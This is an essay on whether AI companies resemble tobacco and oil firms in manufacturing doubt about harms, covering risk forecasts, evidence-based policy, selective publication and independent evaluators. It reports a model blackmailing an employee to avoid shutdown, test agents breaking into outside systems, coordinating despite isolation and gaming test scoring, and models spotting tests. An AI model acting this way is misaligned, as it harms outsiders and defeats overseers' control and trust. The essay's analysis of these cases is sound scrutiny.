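Exxon's example shows that an industry can manufacture doubt about a harm that is still a forecast. A forecast may be easier to dispute than a present harm, since the company doesn't have to explain away deaths that have already happened. But Exxon had good forecasts, and an AI company may not. If the company's own scientists have no idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%, an executive who says "nobody knows" is telling the truth.

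### What climate forecasters had

Climate scientists could calculate how much extra heat a given amount of carbon dioxide would trap. Supran and colleagues use the standard formula:

extra heating = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

The answer is in watts per square metre, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the carbon dioxide gives 5.35 × 0.69, or about 3.7 watts. A rise from 450 to 600 parts per million, the change that Tillerson said the models couldn't handle, gives about 1.5 watts. How much the planet warms for each extra watt is less certain, but forecasters could state their estimate as a range and later compare it with measured temperatures. Teams that built their models separately also got similar answers.

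No formula like this one connects the computing power that goes into an AI model to the chance that the model causes a catastrophe. Researchers can measure some of the ingredients, such as the length of task a model can complete. But to get from a model's ability to finish a 16-hour task to a probability of disaster, a forecaster has to make several more assumptions, such as that a future system will pursue goals its developers didn't intend and that people will fail to notice or stop it. Arguments and laboratory experiments give these assumptions some support, but there is no record of past catastrophes to show whether a forecast of 10% should have been 1%.

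The measurements may also become less reliable as the models improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers could therefore release a model without detecting a dangerous ability. Climate scientists never had this problem, because measuring the atmosphere doesn't change how it behaves.

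Forecasts about AI have also changed a lot. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. New evidence, including ChatGPT, had arrived in between, so the researchers may have been right to change their minds. But an estimate that moved 13 years in one year is less firm than the figure of 0.20°C of warming per decade.

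### How far apart the forecasters are

The most recent large set of estimates is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) about several kinds of disaster. The most extreme was an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress up to 2030, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

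| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe therefore seems to be about the speed of progress. The forecasters' written comments suggest that they also disagreed about how governments would respond. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident of this.

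Individual estimates also vary widely around the median. VentureBeat reported that roughly half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, depending on how the question was worded. One in ten put at least a 25% chance on outcomes about as bad as extinction. Amodei's range is 10% to 25%. People who work full time on these dangers often give figures of 25% or more, though many of them chose the work because they were already worried. These numbers don't all refer to the same event, since humanity could lose control of its future without dying out, but they differ by far more than the definitions can explain.

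People agree more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. The public's lower estimate suggests that if AI companies have been trying to frighten people with talk of disaster, they have had little success.

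### When is a precaution worth its cost?

People who disagree this much about a probability will often disagree about policy too, even if they are all honest. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units of whatever we care about, and that a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the chance of the catastrophe. (The numbers are invented.) If the chance is p, then:

expected saving = ½ × p × 100 = 50p

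The precaution is worth taking when 50p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 2%.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | +4 |
| 95% | 47.5 | +46.5 |

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.5% should oppose the precaution, and one who puts it at 10% should support it. Neither needs to be lying or taking money. The institute's median expert would be exactly undecided if AI progresses slowly and strongly in favour if it progresses rapidly, so two people who otherwise share that expert's views could end up on opposite sides because they disagree about the speed of progress.

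Suppose a legislator refuses to act until the catastrophe is 95% certain. At 94%, the legislator would still reject the precaution, even though it would cost 1 unit and save an expected 47. The tobacco industry's proposed rule about relative risk worked in a similar way. A company that wants delay can ask for 95% certainty without disputing any study or lying.

The example also shows that someone can accept the danger and still honestly oppose a law because they doubt it would work. If the precaution cuts the risk by only a twentieth instead of a half, it isn't worth taking until p reaches 20%, so someone who puts p at 10% should oppose it.

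The size of the loss causes a different problem. If extinction counts as 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.02%, and it keeps falling as the imagined loss grows. Almost any precaution then looks worthwhile, based on a probability that may be little more than a guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of such risks isn't meaningful, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. They are right that nobody can tell 0.02% from 0.2% by introspection. But a legislator who refuses to name a probability still has to vote, and voting against the precaution only makes sense if the chance of the harm is small.

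### The argument over "evidence-based" policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation. It calls this method the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and traces it through the debates on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The paper followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, and his call for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

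To make the point, they print three quotations with the identifying words removed and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the risks might justify the precautions in SB 1047, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

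The three quotations are hard to tell apart, but that is also a problem for the comparison. If honest and dishonest doubters use the same words, readers can't tell from the words which kind a speaker is. People must have said much the same about dangers that came to nothing, and the quiz doesn't include any of those statements. Casper and colleagues also warn readers against jumping to conclusions from quotations out of context, yet the quiz, a few pages later, presents three such quotations.

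Their better argument is that the available evidence on AI is unrepresentative, because companies hold much of it and can choose what to release. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that other developers could have learned from. Lawyers also advise companies not to write dangers down. One guide quoted in the paper warns that an engineer's email to his supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in court. If governments act only on existing evidence, a company benefits from not collecting evidence. Some failures also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and those flights looked like evidence of safety.

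Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Ignorance about a danger may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a bad reason to delay a rule meant to reduce that ignorance. Casper and colleagues list 15 such process measures, including registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part. The United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute, and had proposed parts of two others.

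The earlier example shows how much testing could be worth. Suppose a legislator thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%, and that testing would reveal which. If the legislator takes the precaution without testing, the average chance is 5.25%, so the expected gain is 50 × 5.25% − 1, or about 1.6 units. With the test results, the legislator would take the precaution only in the 10% case, gaining 4 units half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2 units. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than the difference, about 0.4 units.

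So evidence-gathering rules justify a considerable burden on companies, but not an unlimited one. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from a registration rule practically negligible. That is fair for registration but less so for all 15 measures together, which include independent risk assessments and continuous monitoring. They respond to companies' complaints about the burden by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to do the most expensive parts. Some opponents also fear that information from light rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen because the information persuaded somebody, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from persuasive information.

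Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others, who wanted strong evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. According to their critique, five of the 17 had business ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The editors later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which. Failing to disclose those ties was a serious lapse in an article about policy, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and academics with no company ties can hold the same view.

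By July 2025 the two sides were much closer. In a fuller statement that did list company ties, Bommasani and his colleagues acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had misused uncertainty to prevent regulation. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers. Much of this is also on the list of 15. They still put more weight on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, likewise counts predictions and simulations as evidence, along with observed harms.

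Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, which calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy, but it separates risks that have already caused documented harm, such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail, from more uncertain risks that could be severe. A politician can use the dilemma to defend almost any decision, but it at least counts waiting as a choice with its own risks, which a demand for 95% certainty does not.

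Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes a similar case for general readers. Like Casper and colleagues, she quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later regretted his part in the industry's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." "Always" is too strong, because when governments demand proof that a new medicine is safe, the demand delays the medicine. Green's remark is true when the product is already on sale and its critics have to supply the proof, as was the case with cigarettes and is mostly the case with AI.

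### Telling honest doubt from strategic doubt

Exxon's internal memos showed that its public doubt was insincere, but outsiders have very few comparable documents from AI companies. Even an archive of them might mislead, because employees may have learned to write with a future court case in mind, which Akselrad and Proctor call "eavescasting", and to express doubt in writing about things they believe in conversation.

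Without the documents, outsiders can look at whether a company that asks for evidence will help produce it. Someone who sincerely doesn't know whether the risk is 0.5% or 10% should want to find out, and should accept some burden to do so. A company's position on disclosure laws is therefore more revealing than its position on liability. An honest sceptic could have opposed SB 1047, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did. Their failure to back the disclosure rules in SB 53 is harder to explain as a wish for better evidence, though a company with nothing to hide might still prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

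A company that honestly doubts forecasts should also express the same doubt to every audience. If it tells legislators that nobody can predict what AI will do in five years, and tells investors in the same month that AI will transform the economy by then, it is treating forecasts as reliable only when they are good for its share price. Similarly, what Raymond and Tillerson told the public did not match what their own scientists had told the company.

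Another sign is whether the doubter will say in advance what would change their mind. No result could have satisfied the tobacco companies, which kept changing the kind of study they asked for. A legislator could ask an AI executive to name a test result or an incident that would justify a binding rule, record the answer, and return to it if that result or incident occurs. An executive who can't name one probably isn't waiting for evidence, though a sincere person might also struggle to answer, because it is hard to say what would count as early evidence of something that has never happened.

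### What the summer of 2026 added

Until 2026, warnings that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might break into outsiders' computers without permission were mostly forecasts. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which were being tested for hacking ability, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and the research group Redwood published independent ones the same day, according to Fortune.

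METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

Other disclosures soon followed. On 30 July Anthropic announced the three break-ins by its own models, during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and the Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models within hours.

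Neither company denied that its models were responsible. Both published unflattering details, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. This was a great improvement on what Microsoft did after Bing Chat, and quite unlike anything the cigarette companies did with their own cancer research. But the disclosures were not all prompt or voluntary. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the July attack first. OpenAI officials knew about the hijacked German website for weeks before the public did. Anthropic's explanation that the tests were misconfigured was presumably true, but it was also the most comfortable one available, because it puts the fault in the set-up and not in the model.

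Researchers have begun to measure this behaviour too. In September the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some of its safeguards switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Simulated results from two models can't establish a trend or show how often such attacks would happen in the real world, but researchers can track this rate from one model to the next, as climate scientists track temperature.

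None of these events measures the chance of extinction. They happened around tests, and nothing in the reports comes near the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a major harm event of 50 deaths or $100 billion. METR's account of the July attack suggests the agents were making an elaborate attempt to do well on a test rather than to take power. But they did work together and act outside the limits their developers had set, as many arguments for catastrophe assume AI systems will. Those arguments also assume that people will be unable to regain control, but OpenAI contained its agents in July after tracing the attack to them.

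How much the incidents should change anyone's forecast depends on how much more likely they would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Suppose they were twice as likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the forecaster who started at 10% should move to about 18%, and the one who started at 0.5% should move to about 1%. The second forecaster is still below the 2% threshold and would still oppose the precaution. The incidents would have to be about four times as likely in the dangerous world to move that forecaster past the threshold.

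A sceptic could therefore read every report on the Hugging Face attack and still honestly oppose expensive precautions against extinction. But if an OpenAI or Anthropic executive told a committee that break-ins by AI agents were merely hypothetical, the company's own reports would contradict the claim. The executive would be in a much worse position than the sceptic, close to Tillerson's when he said climate models were no good.

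## Does it matter that safety researchers work inside the companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic could publish such reports because they pay people to look for faults in their models. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that about 60 research teams at Anthropic study threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI. Most major AI companies also have a team that tests each new model for the damage it could do. Cigarette companies also hired scientists to investigate the harm their products did, although people who reject the tobacco comparison point to the AI companies' teams on the assumption that a company planning to deny a harm wouldn't hire scientists to study it.

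### Laboratories in the tobacco industry

In 1962 scientists from British American Tobacco and its affiliates met in Southampton to decide what to do about smoking and health. According to PBS, the companies chose a secret research programme that would either disprove the link with lung cancer or find and remove the harmful parts of smoke. They built a laboratory called Harrogate and planned experiments on 6,000 mice. The mood was optimistic, so some of these scientists probably hoped to make a safer cigarette, much as AI safety researchers hope to make a safer model.

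*The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* reports that by the 1980s Philip Morris was routinely testing smoke on cells and rodents, and that it refined its methods at laboratories in Germany and Belgium. The company may have worked abroad because of an alleged pact among manufacturers, described in SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement*, not to do in-house biological research on the cigarettes they sold. William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, testified in 2002 that colleagues and superiors had told him of the pact. His testimony is second-hand, but at least one rival seems to have taken the alleged agreement seriously. In 1981 Frank Colby of R.J. Reynolds complained in a report that Philip Morris was breaking it by keeping animal laboratories on its American premises.

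Oil companies had scientists too. Exxon's forecast global warming well, and they published many of their results in peer-reviewed journals.

### The closing of the "mouse house"

Joseph Bumgarner joined R.J. Reynolds in 1967 to study whether smoking causes emphysema, a disease that destroys the lungs' air sacs, and which parts of the smoke were responsible. He and his colleagues in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, made mice, rats and rabbits inhale smoke through tubes in their noses or throats. Tissue from one animal showed "a diffuse, marked emphysema throughout the lungs", according to internal documents that Bumgarner read from in a 1996 deposition (Los Angeles Times, *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results*, 1996).

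In March 1970 Reynolds ordered Bumgarner and 25 others to hand their notebooks to its legal department, and then fired them. Their supervisors had been praising the work. Managers told them only that the company was changing direction. Bumgarner strongly suspected the real reason was the risk that a subpoena could force Reynolds to give the results to smokers who were suing.

Reynolds denied this. Its lawyer Theodore Grossman said that the division worked mostly for the company's non-tobacco businesses, and that Reynolds needed it less after selling one subsidiary and dropping a planned purchase. He added that the emphysema work had produced no major breakthrough and that other researchers were doing similar studies.

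Bumgarner was speaking 26 years later, in a lawsuit against the industry, and could only guess at the motive. The finding itself is better documented. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces a memo of 15 December 1969, three months before the closure. Its author had just learned from a Reynolds scientist at an industry meeting that rats exposed to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes had developed emphysema. He sent copies to two senior scientists at Philip Morris, so a competitor knew the result while smokers did not. Grossman's business reasons could explain why Reynolds closed a laboratory, but they explain less well why the notebooks went to the lawyers.

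More evidence about who controlled publication comes from a 104-page memo that Reynolds' main outside law firm wrote in 1985, after interviewing company scientists, to prepare for lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says* describes what the scientists told the firm. Lawyers restricted what they could study and publish, and one instructed them to write "alleged" every time they mentioned carcinogens. In the mid-1970s a scientist found a way to remove carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke, and the lawyers refused to let him publish it. He believed they feared the company would then have to adopt a safer but expensive process. Reynolds also had some research done in Germany and kept it there, away from its opponents in America.

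The company's general counsel, Charles Blixt, replied that a company facing lawsuits from hundreds of lawyers would naturally involve its own lawyers in such matters. He was right, and an AI company that is sued often enough will feel pressure to do the same.

Other tobacco companies acted similarly to Reynolds. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), Liggett's former assistant research director testified that the company dropped a safer cigarette in about 1979 for fear of lawsuits and forbade him to publish his work on it. Victor DeNoble testified for the US Department of Justice that Philip Morris promoted him in August 1983 to the grade just below its most senior non-executive scientists. The next year it cancelled the nicotine research he was doing with Paul Mele, and the public learned of the work only a decade later, at hearings in Congress. Philip Morris said that the information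 had been proprietary, and one of its lawyers wrote to Mele that he had violated his confidentiality agreement.

The US Department of Justice's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* (2005) cites Farone's testimony that Philip Morris wanted to bury any research showing that "smoke caused disease or nicotine was addictive". A brief is one side's argument, but California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the judge found a conspiracy to deceive the public and ruled that most of the government's charges were true.

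Tobacco companies employed good scientists, and some of them found the harm but had no power to tell anyone. AI companies differ in this respect only if they publish what their researchers find.

### What AI companies publish

Frontier AI companies usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. Some companies also publish threat reports on how criminals and governments have misused their products, and research papers on models that behave in unintended ways.

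Some of these findings conflicted with the companies' commercial interests. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers put the company's model Claude in charge of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an employee named Kyle was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown within five minutes. CBS News reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, many of which want an AI system they can trust with their email.

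Anthropic made its blackmail finding less damaging to itself in two ways. It reported that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, which gave worried customers little reason to switch. It also said that the behaviour disappeared when it repeated the test after changing Claude. That may well be true, but Anthropic ran both tests, and models have become better at recognising tests.

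In October 2025, OpenAI published a more awkward figure. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company. OpenAI presented the figure alongside improvements it said it had made, and the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Still, no outsider could have calculated it, and a tobacco company's lawyers would have strongly objected to publishing a figure like it.

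The threat reports are also uncomfortable reading. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on companies and foreign governments. A few months earlier it had described misuse by criminals and North Korea. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 were worse, because the models attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to.

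Critics accuse Anthropic of "safety theater". Amodei answered on CBS that people can already check some of the company's claims, while others will depend on the future. He has a point about the published failures, since outsiders with access to the same models can repeat many of the tests, but they can't check what a company has chosen not to publish.

### What the companies can keep back

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and carried his signature.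 OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

A non-disparagement clause goes further than the confidentiality agreement that Mele signed, which protects a company's secrets. It can stop someone from stating an opinion about facts that are already public. OpenAI's threat probably worked without being carried out, because a researcher with most of her savings in the company's shares had a strong reason to say nothing.

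Staff who stay can face other limits. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer replied internally that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, and OpenAI told Wired that it had expanded its economic research. The reported conflict is much milder than the mass firing at Reynolds, and nobody has produced a specific finding that OpenAI buried. But bad news about AI's effect on the economy could bring taxes, regulation or angry voters.

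Current and former researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had tightened its rules on publishing and could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

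Companies have respectable reasons to withhold some research. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a virus would be dangerous, and no firm wants to teach its competitors how to build a better product. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a paper for safety or to avoid embarrassment, because they never see it. Hiscott argues that AI companies have become much more secretive since 2020, even though they carry out a large share of AI safety research.

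### How true results can mislead

A company can leave people with a false belief without publishing anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) showed this with a computer simulation based on the tobacco campaign.

The scientists in the simulation compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. Those who favour B try it on a number of subjects in each round and share the results with some of their colleagues, and everyone who sees the results updates their confidence by Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who do no research, start out sceptical of B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all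 the results and shows the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

In many of the simulations, every scientist ended up more than 99% confident that B was better, while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. All the results the policymakers had seen were real, and none of the scientists was biased.

The propagandist relies on small studies that mislead by chance. Suppose B works 55% of the time and scientists have 1,000 subjects to divide into studies of different sizes. A study is misleading if B works for fewer than half of its subjects.

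| Subjects in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | under 0.1% | almost certainly none |

With a hundred small studies, the propagandist has about 26 genuine but misleading results to share, most often four successes out of ten. Someone who starts out thinking that B's success rate is equally likely to be 55% or 45% would give B a 40% chance of being the better treatment after seeing one such study, and only 12% after seeing five. The same person would be practically certain that B was better after seeing all 1,000 outcomes, if about 550 were successes.

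Weatherall and colleagues found that policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists, when the studies were larger and when B was much better than A. But if each policymaker kept listening to the same few scientists, adding other scientists mostly gave the propagandist more flukes to choose from.

They describe the policymakers' average belief as a tug of war:

belief next round = P × S × belief now

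P, the propagandist's pull, is always below 1, and S, the scientists' pull, is always above 1. If P is 0.8 and S is 1.1 (invented numbers), belief in the truth falls by 12% every round, from 25% to about 13% after five rounds. In that case, a long scientific debate helps the propagandist, even though it may help the scientists avoid settling on a wrong answer too early.

In another version of the simulation, the propagandist pays for research and publishes only the studies whose results went against B. This works best when the studies are as small as possible. With 1,000 subjects, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one person each and publish the roughly 450 failures, and B would appear never to work. In this version, extra independent scientists always help, because the propagandist can't use their results.

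The policymakers in the simulation take every result at face value, without considering how the propagandist chose it, whereas a real legislator who knows that a lobbyist presents only favorable results can discount them. The simulated policymakers could also count a result twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained. The simulation shows how selective publication can mislead people, but not how much of the delay over tobacco it caused.

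### When the developer runs the tests

Safety tests on AI models are easy to divide into small pieces. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of every 100 conversations of a certain kind. A test of 50 such conversations has about a 60% chance of finding no failures (0.99 to the power of 50), while a test of 500 has less than a 1% chance. A developer that runs ten of the small tests should expect about six to find no failures. If it publishes only those six, a regulator sees 300 conversations without a single failure. If the developer had run just 300 conversations and reported them all, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only 5%.

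This can happen without anyone at the company being dishonest. A team might look hard for mistakes in a test that gave an alarming result, find one, and drop the test, without looking as hard at the tests that gave reassuring results.

Choices like these may help explain the funding effect in other fields. Barnes and Bero (1998), for example, examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The industry may have sought out scientists who already agreed with it, so this difference doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind.

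Employees of an AI company depend on it more than most academics depend on a grant, particularly if they own its shares. But safety researchers also build their reputations by finding problems. The blackmail experiment put its authors on national television. A researcher who discovers that a model schemes against its operators will impress colleagues across the field, and the discovery helps a company that wants people to take its warnings seriously. Evidence that the same product makes teenagers lonelier would do much less for the researcher or the company. Any funding effect in AI safety research is therefore probably stronger for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones.

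Outsiders have one advantage over the people who studied cigarettes in the 1960s. Once a company releases a model, anyone can run thousands of test conversations at little cost. In the simulation, this corresponds to a strong pull from independent scientists. But outsiders have to test the right model. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta quietly submitted a specially tuned version of a model for a public comparison and released a different one. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or read its records of what millions of users say. OpenAI could publish its figure on suicidal conversations because it had those records, and outsiders would not have known if it had withheld the figure.

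One partial solution is to make developers register their tests before running them, as drug companies must for many clinical trials. A regulator could then ask what happened to the other four tests. A company could still choose easy tests, but it could no longer drop the ones it failed without anyone noticing.

### Whistleblowers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended two other ways to check what companies say: protecting whistleblowers, and protecting outside evaluators from legal trouble. It avoided claiming that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco companies, and said it was too early to know whether AI companies would keep their public commitments.

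California adopted the whistleblower protection in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Contracts can't take this right away, so terms like OpenAI's could not stop such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, publish safety information about each new frontier model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

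The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws. The danger must also be catastrophic, which in SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These provisions would not protect an economist who thought that a company was withholding bad news about jobs. A similar law would not have helped Bumgarner in 1970 either, because smokers' deaths from emphysema do not result from a single incident.

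Whistleblowers also tend to come forward late. They need to know about the problem, recognise that it is serious and be willing to risk their careers, and the law can help only with the last of these.

### Outside and embedded evaluators

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have published results unfavourable to OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack and on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulation. The British government funds the institute, and METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some of them have given it free access to models and computing power.

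But both depend on companies for access to models before release, and a company that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR said this was not true of its other published reports. It deserves credit for the disclosure, because readers could otherwise have assumed the report was independent.

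In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who are meant to solve the problem of access because they would also see the tests that a company doesn't publish. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

The most concrete step reported that autumn was Anthropic's contract with Accenture. Large consulting firms know how to audit a complicated company, but a firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. No law backs the outside auditors promised in the White House accord. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators in his principles for federal legislation, so he evidently wanted more than voluntary promises.

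Evaluators need more than access to the evidence. Bumgarner had complete access at Reynolds until the day he handed in his notebooks. An embedded evaluator would be in a much better position if they had the right to publish without the company's approval and the company could not withdraw their funding. Companies could still remove dangerous technical details, as long as someone independent checked what they had removed. There will be little evidence that this arrangement works until an embedded evaluator publishes something the company wanted to keep quiet.

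### Does publication pass the three tests?

AI companies employ safety researchers, but several cigarette companies and Exxon also employed scientists who studied the harm their products caused, so employing such researchers does not set AI companies apart. Publication is a clearer difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public about serious failures of their own products, sometimes within weeks of discovering them. No cigarette company did that during the decades it spent disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

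Exxon complicates the comparison because its scientists did publish. Few voters or legislators read climate journals, so the papers did little to stop the company's chief executives from dismissing the science. The AI companies' disclosures have reached newspapers and legislators, which makes them harder to contradict. A 200-page system card that only specialists read could have as little effect as Exxon's papers.

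A company that wants to create doubt needs some control over the evidence, and it gives up part of that control each time it publishes an unwelcome result. Publication therefore passes the third test for failures that companies have admitted, and largely passes it for behaviour that outsiders can reproduce on a released model. It fails the test for harms that show up mainly in a company's private records, such as effects on children who talk to a chatbot every night. The company still decides what outsiders see of those records, as Reynolds did once its lawyers had the notebooks.

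## Does it matter that many staff believe their own warnings?

Joseph Bumgarner saw what smoke did to animals' lungs, but he had no say in what Reynolds told smokers. At some AI companies, the people who say they fear the product include the chief executive. If they mean it, they look like the opposite of cigarette executives, who kept reassuring the public long after their own scientists had become worried. Outsiders can't observe beliefs directly, but they can check what these people said before they had anything to sell and what they have given up since.

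### Before there was a product

Scott Alexander collected the early statements on Astral Codex Ten. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology, he joined a debate about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The 62-page record also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

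These statements are the best evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products, since nobody in 2013 was preparing for a share listing in 2026. Musk is the weakest of the three examples. Alexander says Musk had no AI business ventures in 2014, but he had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Musk said that year that he had done so to keep an eye on the technology. He also agreed to give $10 million to AI safety research, which suggests his warnings were more than marketing.

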